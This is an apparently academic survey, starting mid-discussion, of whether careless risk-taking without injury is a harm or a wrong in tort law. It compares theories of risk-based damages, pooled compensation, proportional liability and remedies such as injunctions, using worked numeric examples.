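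Finkelstein and Placani reply that the injury absorbs the risk, so each person's total harm is 100. Placani compares this to a plant that grows from a seed, since nobody counts the seed in addition to the plant. But if the risk had already made the first person worse off by 50, the shock added only another 50, while the same shock added 75 for the second person. It is hard to see why a shock should do less damage to someone who was more likely to receive it.

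The absorption view makes more sense as a rule about damages, since a court can subtract an earlier award from a later one. But if the shock never came, the first person would keep her $50 for the risk, and the court would still have to explain what the money compensated her for.

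## Whether careless conduct wrongs the people it endangers

Even if a risk is not a harm, Fortune may have wronged the people in the street. A doctor who tells a stranger about a patient's illness breaks a duty to the patient, even if the stranger forgets it at once and no harm follows. Fortune likewise wronged the people in the street if he owed each of them a duty that careless driving alone would break.

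### Hurd's case against

Hurd (2003) argued in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* that people wrong others only by harming them. She was criticizing the legal scholar George Fletcher's 1972 theory that everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security. Under this theory, airlines must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault, because pilots endanger the people below them, who do not endanger the pilots in return. The same rule does not apply when two planes collide, because pilots endanger each other equally.

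Hurd points out that, on a theory like this, injury is not essential to the injustice. Suppose a man keeps an ocelot, a kind of wildcat, and it escapes and mauls a child. On Fletcher's reasoning, the owner was already taking more than his share of security when he brought the animal home, and the mauling adds nothing to that injustice. People who create unequal risks should therefore be "taxed for risks, not sued for harms". Fletcher did not draw this conclusion, but Hurd thinks it follows from his premises, which she rejects.

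Hurd argues in part that risks are estimates, not events. Like Stephen Perry, she holds that in a deterministic world an injury that doesn't happen never had any real chance of happening. An estimate depends on somebody's evidence, and Fletcher's theory needs a single standpoint from which to compare the risks that two people impose on each other. Using either party's standpoint would be unfair to the other, and nobody has a God's-eye view. Hurd doubts that a person does wrong by exceeding a limit calculated from a standpoint nobody occupies.

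This is a serious problem for Fletcher, who may have to compare the risk from one neighbour's ocelot with the risk from another's habit of hanging safes over the pavement. But a duty of care doesn't require that comparison. A court can judge Fortune on the evidence a sensible driver in his position would have had, and on that evidence looking away was dangerous.

Hurd could accept this and say it shows only how badly Fortune behaved. She separates culpability (how blameworthy a person is) from wrongdoing, which she defines as inflicting an unjustified harm on somebody. If you walk under a hanging safe without knowing it is there, and it doesn't fall, you are no worse off. Whoever hung it may deserve punishment under criminal law, but tort law corrects wrongs, and by Hurd's maxim of "No harm, no foul," you have not been wronged.

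Hurd admits that she is not using "wrongdoing" in its ordinary sense, so her definition can't settle whether people have a complaint when someone endangers them. Suppose a man burns leaves beside your shed on a windy day while you are away, but the wind drops and nothing else catches fire. Anyone who hears about it may think him a fool. But if he apologizes, he should apologize to you, and only you can forgive him. Hurd could say that you have more reason than other people to care how foolish he was. That would explain why you are angrier than your neighbours, but not why they can't forgive him on your behalf.

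A more radical reply is that carelessness is not directed at anyone. In *Negligence in the Air*, Hurd and Moore argue against the standard view that negligence is always towards particular people and with respect to particular harms. If they are right, the man with the bonfire was careless but not towards you, which makes it harder to explain why he should apologize to you and not to the whole street.

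### Wrongs that need no harm

Hurd's maxim is also hard to reconcile with torts that leave no one worse off, such as a doctor stroking an anaesthetized patient's hair or a stranger crossing someone's field. Hurd could say, as Lazar does, that these acts set back an interest in control over one's body or land. But if "harm" is that broad, she needs to explain why it doesn't also cover setbacks to an interest in not being carelessly endangered.

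These cases refute the maxim, but they don't show that Fortune wronged anyone. The doctor touched his patient, while Fortune touched nobody. To get from the doctor's case to Fortune's, we need a principle about risking a wrong. In *What's Wrong with Risk?*, Parr and Slavny (2019) defend the principle that if it is wrong to do something, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it. They think this is plausible whatever makes the act wrong, and they use it against accounts that explain the wrongness of risk by harm or by lost autonomy.

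Suppose two women are under anaesthetic, and only one has agreed to let medical students examine her. The consultant sends the students in without checking which woman agreed, and by luck they examine the right one. Nobody touched the other patient, and an examination would not have injured her. But the consultant left it to chance whether strangers would examine her against her will, and she would have good reason to complain if she found out. Parr and Slavny's principle is only about which acts are wrong, but if this act wronged anyone, the obvious person is the patient who refused.

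### How much the duty would forbid

A duty never to endanger anyone would be absurd, since every car journey endangers somebody. A fixed limit on risk doesn't work well either, because whether a driver exceeds it depends on whether we measure the risk per trip or per year. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of killing a bystander, and an ordinary trip carries a chance of one in ten million. Each trip falls within the limit, but a thousand trips a year add up to a chance of about one in ten thousand, which is above it.

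Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, agrees that the most natural ways of extending moral prohibitions to risky acts have consequences that are hard to accept. He blames the assumption that we should multiply the badness of an act by its probability. In his view, a person who can't know whether an act is in her power has different actions to choose from, so her choice is not just a choice under certainty with the badness scaled down. If so, a rule against injuring people does not automatically forbid every act with a small chance of injuring them, and a duty about risk can have its own limits.

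The law already has such a limit, because the duty of care covers only unreasonable risks. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula, under which a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the injury, P, multiplied by its size, L. Simons, in *Exploring Nonconsequentialist Accounts of Negligence and Risky Tradeoffs*, discusses a baseball stadium whose owner must decide how much netting to put up. Suppose more netting would cost $20,000 a season and remove a 2% chance of a $500,000 injury. The expected injury is $10,000, so under the formula the owner may leave the netting out. If the netting cost $5,000, leaving it out would be negligent. Simons asks whether the owner should judge the trade-off in these economic terms or by some other moral standard.

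Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, doubts that anyone has supplied another standard. Many philosophers object to adding up costs and benefits across different people, but Fried argues that when they have to say how much care a person should take, they either postpone the answer or give one that looks much like adding up. This is a problem for the idea that carelessness wrongs the spectators. If the owner's duty depends on a sum that includes ticket prices and the view from thousands of seats, a spectator who complains about the netting seems to be objecting that the owner miscalculated, not to how the owner treated her.

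But a sum can determine what someone owes without determining whom he owes it to. The market price of a used car depends on what thousands of strangers would pay, yet a buyer who agrees to pay that price owes it to the seller. Similarly, the formula might determine how much netting is enough, while the owner owes that netting to the people sitting behind it.

### One act seen at two times

Fried also accuses tort theorists of treating risking and harming as two kinds of conduct, when they are the same conduct seen at different times. She defines an act as an activity with a given level of precaution, so driving at 50 miles an hour is one act and driving at 65 is another. A driver can choose between these acts, but if he drives at 65, he can't choose whether he hits someone.

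The charge bears on Stephen Perry's later work. After arguing that risk is not a harm, Perry gave a rights-based account of negligence in a 2009 essay and again in *Torts, Rights, and Risk* (2014). In the 2009 version, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the basic right is roughly that other people not cause you foreseeable physical harm through unreasonably risky conduct towards you. On this account, Fate violated the right but Fortune did not.

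Fried argues that the injury can't help us decide which conduct is unreasonably risky. When a driver is deciding whether to look at a shop window, "do not injure anyone by driving carelessly" and "do not drive carelessly" amount to the same instruction. So whatever made Fate's driving impermissible was also true of Fortune's. This is a difficulty for Hurd, because on her definition a driver has to wait to find out whether he is doing wrong.

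It is less awkward for Perry, who can say that his right identifies who may claim compensation, not how people should drive. Fried herself separates these questions, and she criticizes theorists for confusing what the state should prohibit with who should bear the cost. A state might allow a mining company to blast and still make it pay for broken windows, or it might forbid careless driving and pay the victims from a fund. Fried is interested only in what the state should prohibit, so her argument shows that Fate and Fortune made the same impermissible choice, but not that Fortune's choice wronged the people in the street or that he owes them anything.

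Perry's definition doesn't rule out a wrong to the people endangered either. Its phrase "conduct towards one" suggests that a driver can treat a person carelessly before he injures her. Perry also accepted in 2003 that people can have rights that protect their interest in safety. He would need a further argument to show that the right against injury is the only right careless drivers can violate.

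### A duty that depends on evidence and a right that depends on facts

Ramakrishnan denies that tort liability rests on having wronged the claimant. This position depends on separating duties of care from rights against injury, which most tort theorists treat as counterparts.

As Ramakrishnan uses the term, a moral duty tells people how to act on the evidence they have. If a man has reason to believe that setting off dynamite will kill a woman nearby, he owes it to her not to set it off, and he wrongs her if he does. A right against injury depends instead on what actually happens. In an example from Judith Thomson, a woman flips a light switch at home and electrocutes a man through a current that nobody could have foreseen. She infringes his right against injury, but she doesn't mistreat him or break any duty of care.

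On Perry's definition, the woman at the light switch infringes no right, because she did nothing unreasonably risky. Ramakrishnan thinks she does infringe a right, and that carelessness matters later, in deciding whether she is responsible enough to have to pay. His principle is roughly that if you culpably and foreseeably risk infringing someone's right against injury, and you do infringe it, you owe that person compensation. The more culpable you are, the less foreseeable the injury has to be.

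Ramakrishnan thinks European legal codes come close to stating this principle openly. The Italian Civil Code requires anyone who intentionally or negligently causes "unjust damage" to pay for it, and does not mention a wrong to the particular claimant. He argues that English and American courts enforce much the same morality, although the wording of their torts suggests that a defendant must have wronged the person who sues him.

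To show that this wording is misleading, he needs cases in which someone should compensate a person they did not wrong. Suppose a builder working near a house investigates who owns it and finds every reason to believe that Alma is the only owner. He then carelessly destroys the house, and it turns out that Bessie owned it too. He must compensate both women, but his evidence indicated that there was no second owner towards whom he could be careless.

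Defenders of the usual view, including Weinrib and Oberdiek, say that people can owe duties to others under a general description, such as "the owners of that house". Ramakrishnan replies with a second case. A factory owner carelessly releases toxic chemicals that endanger nearby residents and neighbouring land. He has excellent reason to believe that the landowner, whoever it is, holds shares in the factory and has agreed to the risk. In fact, she has not agreed. Given his evidence, he was careless towards the residents but not towards the landowner under any description, yet he surely owes her for the damage to her land.

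Courts already decide some real cases this way. If a man shoots at one person and hits another who was behind a bush, where he could not have known anyone was, courts hold him liable by pretending that he meant to hit the second person. A woman whose wife is killed by a careless driver can recover for her own loss, although the driver owed the duty of care to her wife. Such cases make it hard to maintain that people can sue only for wrongs to themselves.

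Nobody seems to have published a reply to Ramakrishnan yet. Keating's *Seven Critics* (2026) answers other critics who ask whether torts are really wrongs, but it came out two months before Ramakrishnan's article. Ramakrishnan does not claim to know why responsibility for infringing a right should create a duty to compensate, or why that duty should usually cover only foreseeable injuries. A woman who plays carelessly with fireworks owes compensation if she blows someone up, but not if the noise wakes a bear that attacks someone, even though she could have avoided either result just as easily by leaving the fireworks alone.

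### What this implies for harmless risk

Ramakrishnan directly mentions near misses only in a footnote, where he suggests that a near miss may call for an apology. Most of the last row of this table is therefore an inference from his definitions.

| Case | Breach of a duty of care to this person? | Infringement of this person's right against injury? | Compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careless driver hits a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
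| A freak current from a light switch electrocutes someone | No | Yes | No, though there may be a weaker reason to help |
| The builder destroys a house that Bessie unforeseeably co-owns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fortune looks away and hits no one | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |

The first inference is fairly safe. If the man with the dynamite wrongs the woman by ignoring the evidence that he will kill her, he has treated her the same way even if a damp fuse prevents the explosion. Fortune had evidence that he might hit someone and gave it too little weight. That risk was much smaller than the risk from the dynamite, but the law already treats it as large enough to require care.

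The second inference holds only if people have no right against danger itself. Ramakrishnan's list of protected interests includes body, property, liberty and reputation, and he leaves it open-ended. But a right against danger would fit badly into his scheme, because his rights depend on the facts, while the risk that makes driving careless depends on the evidence. If the right covered only dangers that exist in fact, most people in Fortune's street would struggle to show that they had been in danger.

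The third inference follows from the second, but only for compensation. The examples of the builder and the factory owner show that a defendant can owe compensation without having wronged the claimant, but not that someone who has wronged a person owes her nothing. A wrong might be unnecessary for damages and still be enough for some other response. Ramakrishnan's footnote about apologies suggests this, as does his description of torts as identifying when a defendant owes compensation "or other forms of remedial relief".

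Ramakrishnan also accepts that a breach of a duty of care can sometimes be the real basis of a claim. Suppose a firefighter promises Ann that he will take reasonable care to protect her land, but carelessly lets a fire destroy a field she owns jointly with Ben. Ramakrishnan thinks the firefighter is liable to Ann but not to Ben, because he took on a duty to her alone. Although this example involves actual damage, it suggests that a claim for carelessness alone would be easier to justify against someone who had accepted responsibility for the claimant's safety, such as an employer or a doctor, than against a passing driver.

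Ramakrishnan's account also makes trespass a weaker precedent for claims by people who were endangered but not injured. A camper who burns a log must pay if it turns out to belong to someone else, even if he could not have known. If the log were really a person whom a villain had expertly disguised, the camper would not be liable, although the injury would be far worse. Ramakrishnan explains this difference by the other purposes that courts have given the property torts, such as settling who owns what. If he is right, the landowner's claim against a harmless trespasser doesn't show that courts give people redress simply because someone has wronged them.

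### From a wrong to a remedy

Someone who shows that Fortune wronged them has not yet shown that the law owes them redress. Redress is also a demand on a court, so they must show that a court should get involved and that it could order something worth having. If Fortune owes the people in the street an apology, one that a judge forces out of him is worth very little. Adar and Perry's charge of incoherence doesn't establish that the law owes redress to the people he wronged, because the state can enforce the duty through fines, as Zipursky suggests.

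The gap is narrower while the danger continues. Workers who ask a court to stop their employer from filling the workshop with asbestos dust are asking only for the care he already owes them. They don't have to prove that his past carelessness created a new obligation, as they would if he had already stopped.

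## Proposals to make people pay for the risks they impose

*Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, by the philosopher David McCarthy (1997), defends a theory on which Fortune owed compensation to the people in the street, although he injured none of them. But on the same theory, his obligation to pay them if he hit them may itself have compensated them in full, even though he paid them nothing.

The theory holds that people have a right not to have others impose risks of harm on them, and that someone who infringes another person's right must, other things being equal, compensate her. Neither claim depends on an injury occurring or on risk being a harm, so Stephen Perry's argument that risk is not a harm does not refute the theory.

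### A right that every driver infringes

A right not to be put at risk seems to forbid far too much, including every car journey. McCarthy replies that people may sometimes infringe a right if they compensate its holder afterwards. For example, Hal may take Carla's insulin to save his life, but he should then compensate her.

On this view, which he takes from Judith Thomson, an infringement is permissible if it does enough good to outweigh the burden on the person whose right is infringed. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a hundred-unit harm. An ordinary drive burdens each bystander so little that a trip to the shops can justify it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting a dying passenger to hospital.

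McCarthy argues against limiting the right to high risks, using the case of Smith, who wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical cheaply. Dumping it in a pond would expose one neighbour to a one-in-100,000 chance of death, while pouring it into a river would expose a million people to a one-in-a-million chance each. If only the neighbour's risk counts as high, using the river infringes nobody's right, even though it can be expected to kill one person and using the pond almost certainly won't kill anyone. If the right covers all risks, using the river infringes a million people's rights a little. McCarthy admits that it is difficult to say how such small infringements add up.

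### Paying at once or paying later

Suppose someone exposes you to a one-in-ten chance of losing $100. Under what McCarthy calls the direct payment rule, that person pays you $10 straight away, and you keep it whether or not you lose the $100. This is the simplest kind of risk-based damages, money owed for imposing a risk.

Under the natural lottery rule, he pays nothing now but must pay you the full $100 if you lose it. You will either lose nothing or get your money back, so you are no worse off than if he had left you alone. On this reasoning, the guarantee fully compensates you for the risk, even if you never collect on it. If he did the same thing to a hundred people, he could expect to pay about $1,000 under either rule.

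The natural lottery rule looks much like present law, under which Fate, but not Fortune, pays. One can recognize this resemblance without accepting that people have a right against risk.

*Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* similarly describes ordinary negligence law as exposing a careless person to a risk of liability equal to the foreseeable risk he creates for others.

McCarthy thinks the natural lottery rule should govern most risks because it is much easier to apply. If a danger injures one person in 10,000, direct payment requires 10,000 times as many payments as the natural lottery rule. To pay directly, Fortune would also have to find everyone who was in the street and work out how likely he had been to hit each of them, whereas nobody needs to know the probability under the natural lottery rule.

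Direct payment also does little for the people who are eventually injured. If Fate's glance gave Hurt a one-in-10,000 chance of a $5 million injury, Fate would owe him $500 and nothing more, even if the collision put Hurt in a wheelchair. Hurt could not add a claim for the injury, because the theory includes no separate right not to be harmed. If it included both rights, an injured person could demand payment twice for the same injury. In principle, Hurt could spend the $500 on insurance, but only if he received it before the collision.

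The resemblance to present law is also incomplete. A careful driver imposes some risk too, so if he hits someone he seems to owe compensation, just as Hal owes Carla for the insulin, but negligence law would not make him pay. McCarthy (1996), in *Liability and risk*, had already criticized the usual requirements of fault, harm and causation. Handfield and Pisciotta, who defend the theory, suggest that only careless conduct should count as imposing a risk, which would bring the theory closer to the law.

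### A pool of ten drivers

Handfield and Pisciotta add a hybrid rule. Everyone who carelessly imposes a risk owes its expected cost, as under direct payment, but the money goes only to people who are injured.

In their example, ten people drive, and each imposes a 5% chance of injury on each of the other nine. Compensating an injury costs $200, so the expected cost of endangering one other driver is 5% of $200, or $10. Each driver therefore owes $90 for endangering the other nine, and the ten drivers together owe $900.

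The expected claims come to the same amount. Each of the ten drivers could be injured by any of the nine others, which makes ninety possible injuries. If each has a five per cent chance of happening, the expected number is 4.5, and at $200 per injury the claims total $900.

But the number of injuries in a year is never exactly the average of four and a half. Four injuries leave $100 in the pool, five leave it $100 short, and eight leave it $700 short. If injuries are independent, the pool will be short in almost half of all years, so it needs to save the surplus from years with four or fewer injuries. If the drivers took back any surplus and never paid more than $90 each, injured drivers would on average receive less than full compensation.

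The number of injuries varies proportionally less from year to year in a larger pool. If 10,000 drivers each created the same total danger as one of the ten, they could expect about 4,500 injuries a year, and chance would rarely change that number by more than 3%. This is true only if the accidents happen independently. One explosion that injured most of the members could empty a pool of any size.

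Under the natural lottery rule, nearly two-thirds of the ten drivers would pay nothing in a typical year, and the others would pay at least $200 each. The pool avoids the problem raised in *Accident Law for Egalitarians* that luck gives people different liabilities for similar wrongs. It also prevents the shortfall in Finkelstein's fund, to which a hundred delivery firms each contributed the $500 they had saved by skipping a brake service. If each firm had a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing the $80,000 injury, each would pay $800, and the expected payments would cover the expected claims.

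### Schroeder's pool and Simons's remedies

The hybrid rule resembles an earlier proposal in Schroeder's *Corrective Justice and Liability for Increasing Risks* (1990). Handfield and Pisciotta report that he advocated pooling risks and held that it is unfair to judge people by information they did not have when they acted. On this view, we should judge Fate and Fortune alike, because when they looked away, neither knew whether the traffic ahead had slowed.

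That is persuasive about how badly they drove, but it doesn't settle who should pay for Hurt's wheelchair, because what people owe can differ from how much they are to blame.

Simons published a comment on Schroeder's article in the same law review and returned to the subject in his 1992 critique of Coleman. He saw the duty to compensate as a feasible way of respecting a victim's right after someone has violated it. On this view, loss need not be central to corrective justice, and the payment could be for the risk itself, before an injury or perhaps after it. Risk-based damages are therefore permissible, but not necessarily better than alternatives such as an injunction.

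He also pointed out that if people were liable for the risk itself, a careless person could not escape liability by proving that she had injured nobody. Someone who proved that he had been injured might also not recover his full loss, as with Hurt's $500.

Other supporters of risk-based claims rely on deterrence. *Compensation for Mere Exposure to Risk* discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Robinson to make people liable for creating risks, partly in the hope of reducing accidents. Robinson acknowledged that the proposal seems to conflict with tort law's requirements of loss, fault and causation. Rosenberg, writing in the *New York University Law Review* about mass exposure to dangerous products, considers deterrence the strongest justification for such claims, and perhaps the only one. If deterrence is the only justification, a fine paid to the state might work just as well. McCarthy's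 theory, by contrast, includes a reason to pay the people who were in danger, since the right belongs to them.

### Injuries that nobody can trace

Proposals of this kind are most attractive when nobody can tell which injuries a careless person caused. Handfield and Pisciotta imagine a careless exposure that raises people's chance of cancer from 10% to 15%. Suppose a factory leak does this to 1,000 people, and each cancer costs the patient $300,000. About 150 of the 1,000 will develop cancer, but about 100 would have done so anyway, so the leak causes about 50 cases, a third of the total.

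No patient can prove that the leak probably caused her cancer, because the odds are two to one against it. The company therefore pays nothing for the fifty cancers it caused. If the leak had raised the risk to 25% instead, it would have caused 150 of 250 cancers. Every patient could then show a 60% probability that the leak caused her cancer, and the company would have to pay for a hundred cancers it did not cause.

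McCarthy also proposed a rule of proportional shares, under which a person who imposes a risk pays only if the harm occurs, and then only a share of the loss equal to his share of the total risk. The leak accounts for five of the fifteen percentage points, so the company would pay each patient a third of her losses.

| Rule | Who receives money | Amount for each person | Total cost to the company |
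|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof of causation | Nobody | $0 | $0 |
| Direct payment | All 1,000 people exposed | $15,000 | $15 million |
| Natural lottery | The 50 people the leak made ill, if anyone could identify them | $300,000 | $15 million |
| Proportional shares | All 150 people who fall ill | $100,000 | $15 million |

The last three rules cost the company the same, but only proportional shares keep the money for people who are ill without requiring anyone to work out which of them the leak affected. The hybrid pool would not solve this problem, because its managers would still have to determine whether someone's carelessness had injured a patient, even though they would not have to identify that person.

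A similar problem arose in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), in which the California Supreme Court divided liability for the drug DES by market share. According to *Accounting for Risk Disparity* (2006), as many as 300 companies may have produced DES to the same formula, and pharmacists used whatever brand they had. Under the court's rule, a company with 20% of the market would pay 20% of each claimant's losses. Over many cases, this should come to about what the company would have owed if pharmacists had kept perfect records.

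Market share measures risk only if every company's product is equally dangerous. Twenty-five years after courts first adopted the market share rule, *Beyond Market Share Liability* reported that they had insisted on perfectly interchangeable products and so had applied the rule to very few. Geistfeld (2006) found that a strong plurality of courts had rejected it as a radical departure from the principle of causation. Scholars have explained the rule as compensating claimants for wrongful risk, but only once they are injured. On that reading, it supports making each company pay a proportional share, but not paying people who are still well.

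Claims for a lost chance of recovery raise a similar problem in medicine. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of surviving a tumour, her doctor carelessly overlooks it until the chance has fallen to 15%, and she dies. She would probably have died anyway, so under the ordinary test the doctor owes nothing. A court that compensated for the lost chance might award a quarter of full damages, for the 25 percentage points she lost. The trial judge in *Hotson* made a similar award, but the House of Lords reversed it.

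The lost-chance award is slightly lower than a proportional share. Of a hundred such patients, 85 die, and the doctor's carelessness accounts for 25 of the deaths. Paying a quarter of full damages for each of the 85 deaths would cover only about 21 of those 25. To cover all 25, the doctor must pay either about 29% of full damages for each death, as proportional shares require, or a quarter to every patient, including the survivors, as direct payment requires.

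### Ripstein's objections

Ripstein argued in a 1999 book that anyone who bases liability on risk can no longer explain why carelessness should be the ground of liability or why the claimant's loss should determine the damages.

Handfield and Pisciotta discuss a hang-glider who lands in a field where someone is walking. Neither would be in danger of this collision without the other, so we need a baseline for saying who imposed the risk on whom. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest using the law's standard of care. If everyone is careful, nobody has imposed a risk, and if only one person is careless, he has imposed all the additional risk.

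This makes the theory fit the law, but it doesn't explain why carelessness matters. They acknowledge that careful drivers endanger people, so treating careful driving as riskless is a kind of legal fiction. They leave open whether any principled account of risk would draw the line in the same place. Ripstein's first objection therefore still has some force. McCarthy could avoid it by accepting that careful drivers must pay too, but he would then be defending strict liability.

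Handfield and Pisciotta's answer about damages is stronger. If a guarantee to pay for the actual loss fully compensates a person for the risk, the theory can explain why courts base damages on her loss. But this explanation holds only because the natural lottery rule is convenient. If a sensor in every car could measure each danger cheaply and transfer compensation automatically, the theory would give much less reason to wait for an injury. Handfield and Pisciotta consider this flexibility an advantage because they want a standard for reforming the law as well as an explanation of it.

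Ripstein also denied that lost-chance cases impose liability for risk, because he thought the loss of the chance was itself the harm. Handfield and Pisciotta see no difference between losing a chance and being put at risk. If a person's risk of cancer rises from 10% to 15%, her chance of escaping it falls from 90% to 85%. If a lost chance is a harm, Ripstein has to explain why Fortune's pedestrians did not suffer a small one. He could answer that a doctor undertakes to protect her patient's chances and a passing driver does not, but then liability would depend on the undertaking and not on the lost chance alone.

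His argument about *Sindell* was stronger. He argued that the court kept the requirement of causation but shifted the burden of proof to the companies at fault. Handfield and Pisciotta concede that this is probably the better reading of the law, but reply that shifting the burden can't help someone whose illness has not appeared and may never appear. They do not answer his broader complaint that liability for risk would have a different basis from liability in the rest of the law.

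### When the guarantee is worthless

In their example, medical scientists inadvertently expose Jones, a hospital visitor, to radiation. The exposure slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer, and nobody will know for some time whether she has it. Under the natural lottery rule, the scientists would pay her only once she was dying, when no sum could make up for the loss of her life.

Before a fatal accident, a person might accept money to run the risk of it. Suppose the added chance of death is one in a thousand, and she would agree to it for $10,000. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest paying her that amount now. A court could not calculate it by multiplying the probability of death by full compensation for dying, because no amount would fully compensate her. Her willingness to accept $10,000 for a small risk also doesn't imply that she would accept certain death for $10 million.

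Even this price may be too low, because Jones never had the chance to refuse. Handfield and Pisciotta acknowledge that paying for a risk afterwards may differ from buying permission to impose it. But Jones would at least receive the money while she could use it.

Bankruptcy can make a guarantee of compensation nearly worthless even when money could repair the loss. Suppose a driver with $25,000 of insurance and no other assets exposes someone to a one-in-10,000 chance of a $5 million injury. The expected harm is $500, but a promise to pay at most $25,000 if the injury occurs is worth only $2.50 in advance. The driver could pay the $500 today even though he could never pay $5 million.

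McCarthy accepts that people who impose risks are not certain to pay, and notes that they might fail to make direct payments too. But a direct payment is due immediately and is usually much smaller. His test is whether a rule would fully compensate the person in danger if the person imposing the risk were guaranteed to comply with it. The natural lottery rule passes this test even when everyone can foresee that the person imposing the risk will be unable to comply, so the person in danger will not be compensated. McCarthy also wants the rule whose actual value to the person in danger comes as close as practicable to full compensation, which is a reason to choose a different rule in such cases.

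As an alternative, Simons suggests that people in danger might have a right to advance assurance, such as a bond or insurance, that the person endangering them can pay for any injury. For example, the owner of a chemical depot might have to set aside $50 million before the first delivery. This keeps the advantages of the natural lottery rule, since nobody has to price the risk for each neighbour or pay those who are never hurt.

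A bond would protect the neighbours if the owner went bankrupt, but it would not help those killed in an explosion. It would also not fully cover damage of $500 million. For losses like these, the neighbours would need a remedy before the explosion, either payment for the danger or an order to remove the chemicals.

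## The proposal to make negligence actionable without harm

The neighbours of a chemical depot could seek such an order in negligence if they did not first have to prove an injury. Adar and Perry would remove that obstacle. They propose to make negligence actionable per se, as trespass is, so that a person could sue as soon as someone unreasonably exposed her to a foreseeable danger. She would still have to prove harm to get compensation, but not to bring a claim. (Ronen Perry, who wrote the article with Yehuda Adar, is not the Stephen Perry who argued that risk is not a harm.)

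They argue that the present law contradicts itself, that it is unfair, and that it prevents too few accidents.

### Whether the law contradicts itself

The argument from coherence has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The law of negligence says that a person who takes less than reasonable care breaches a legal duty.
2. A breach of a legal duty is a legal wrong, and a legal wrong calls for some legal response.
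3. The harm requirement rules out any response until someone is hurt, and so treats the breach as no wrong at all.
4. The law therefore contradicts itself, and has to give up either the duty of care or the harm requirement.

Adar and Perry would give up the harm requirement rather than the duty of care. They think that without the duty, courts would lose a useful way to limit liability, and people might conclude that they are free to be careless as long as they pay for any injuries. Dropping the harm requirement would also bring negligence into line with breach of contract and with the torts that do not require loss.

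Someone will reject the first premise if they think a driver's only duty is not to injure people carelessly, which would mean that Fortune breached no duty. Adar and Perry answer that negligence law has never imposed an absolute duty to avoid harm, only a duty to keep risks to a reasonable level. This is true, but the duty not to injure people carelessly is not absolute either, since a careful driver who hits someone has not breached it.

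Adar and Perry also ask what could make the injury wrongful if the carelessness that led to it was not. The tort of deceit suggests an answer. A lie that nobody believes is not deceit, but once someone relies on it and loses money, the loss is wrongful because a lie caused it. They concede in a footnote that they can't use an argument from internal coherence against the harm requirement in deceit. Their case against the harm requirement in negligence therefore depends on lawyers describing carelessness by itself as a "breach of duty".

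Many English judges would call this description loose. According to van Boom's *Comparative notes on injunction and wrongful risk-taking* (2010), the dominant view in England is that negligence includes no free-standing duty of care. In *Rothwell*, the pleural plaques case, Lord Scott said that the victim of negligence "must await events". A court can hold this view consistently, but it must accept that an employer who fills a workshop with asbestos dust has not yet breached any duty in negligence.

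### Fairness to the people in danger

A consistent rule can still be unfair. Adar and Perry give three reasons why carelessness wrongs the people it endangers: it breaches a duty to them, it fails to respect them as equals, and it threatens important interests such as life and health. They think each reason is enough by itself.

The first reason will not persuade anyone who rejected the argument from coherence. The support offered for the third is a list of danger's side effects, such as fear and expense. These are real burdens, but not every danger has them, and Fortune's had none.

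The second reason is more promising. Everyone is entitled to the same freedom to act and the same safety, and the standard of care sets the balance between the two. A careless driver takes more freedom than this allows and leaves other people less safe than they should be, whether or not he hits anyone. (Hurd would say that he does no wrong without causing harm, but Adar and Perry reply that many torts and crimes require none.)

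This explains why the people in the street might resent what Fortune did, but not why they should be able to sue him. A man who votes twice takes more than his share of influence, even if his candidate would have won anyway, and we leave it to the state to prosecute him. The best distinction is that carelessness, unlike double voting, endangers particular people. Adar and Perry give a similar answer to Weinrib's claim that only an injury singles out a victim. The argument is more convincing for an employer's workers than for whoever happened to be near Fortune's car.

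### Preventing accidents before they happen

On the economic view, courts make careless people pay after an accident so that others will take worthwhile precautions. Adar and Perry see no reason to wait for the accident if a court can already identify the missing precaution.

The threat of damages would be enough to deter negligence if everyone knew the risks and always paid for the injuries they caused. But people misjudge risks, insurance shields them from some of the cost, and some could never pay the damages they would owe. Suppose the owner of a chemical depot could fit a $20,000 valve that would remove a 1% chance of a $10 million explosion. The expected harm is $100,000, so he is negligent if he leaves the valve out. But if he owns only $1 million, that is the most he can lose in damages, and a 1% chance of losing it costs him only $10,000 on average, which is less than the price of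 the valve. A court could give him a reason to fit the valve by ordering him to do so, or by charging him $100,000 for the risk before any explosion happens.

This is a strong argument for acting early, especially when the possible harm far exceeds the defendant's assets. Whether the neighbours should be the ones to act is less clear, since an inspector could also order the owner to fit the valve. Adar and Perry leave open how far public regulation should take precedence. Private claims would be most useful where there is no inspector, or where the inspector has done nothing and the neighbours know about the danger.

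### The menu of remedies

Adar and Perry consider five remedies other than compensation. Suppose an employer could protect fifty workers from harmful dust by installing a $30,000 ventilation system but doesn't. As a result, each worker has a 1% chance of an illness that would cost $400,000.

| Remedy | What a worker might get | If the danger has passed | If the danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|
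| Injunction | An order to install the system | No use | Stops the danger |
| Nominal damages | A token sum | Records the wrong | Also establishes that the employer may not go on as before |
| Punitive damages | A sum large enough to punish the employer | Punishes him and deters others | May also push him to install the system |
| Surrender of profits | $600, if the workers share the $30,000 he saved | Takes away his gain | Removes his financial reason for not installing the system |
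| Risk-based damages | $4,000, which is 1% of $400,000 | Deters other employers | Makes it cheaper to install the system than to pay |

An injunction is the best remedy for a continuing danger. Adar and Perry propose that courts presume in favour of an injunction when someone's personal safety is at stake and the defendant could take simple, effective precautions. If Buckley, the railway pipefitter, had obtained an injunction in his first year around asbestos, he could have avoided much of his exposure.

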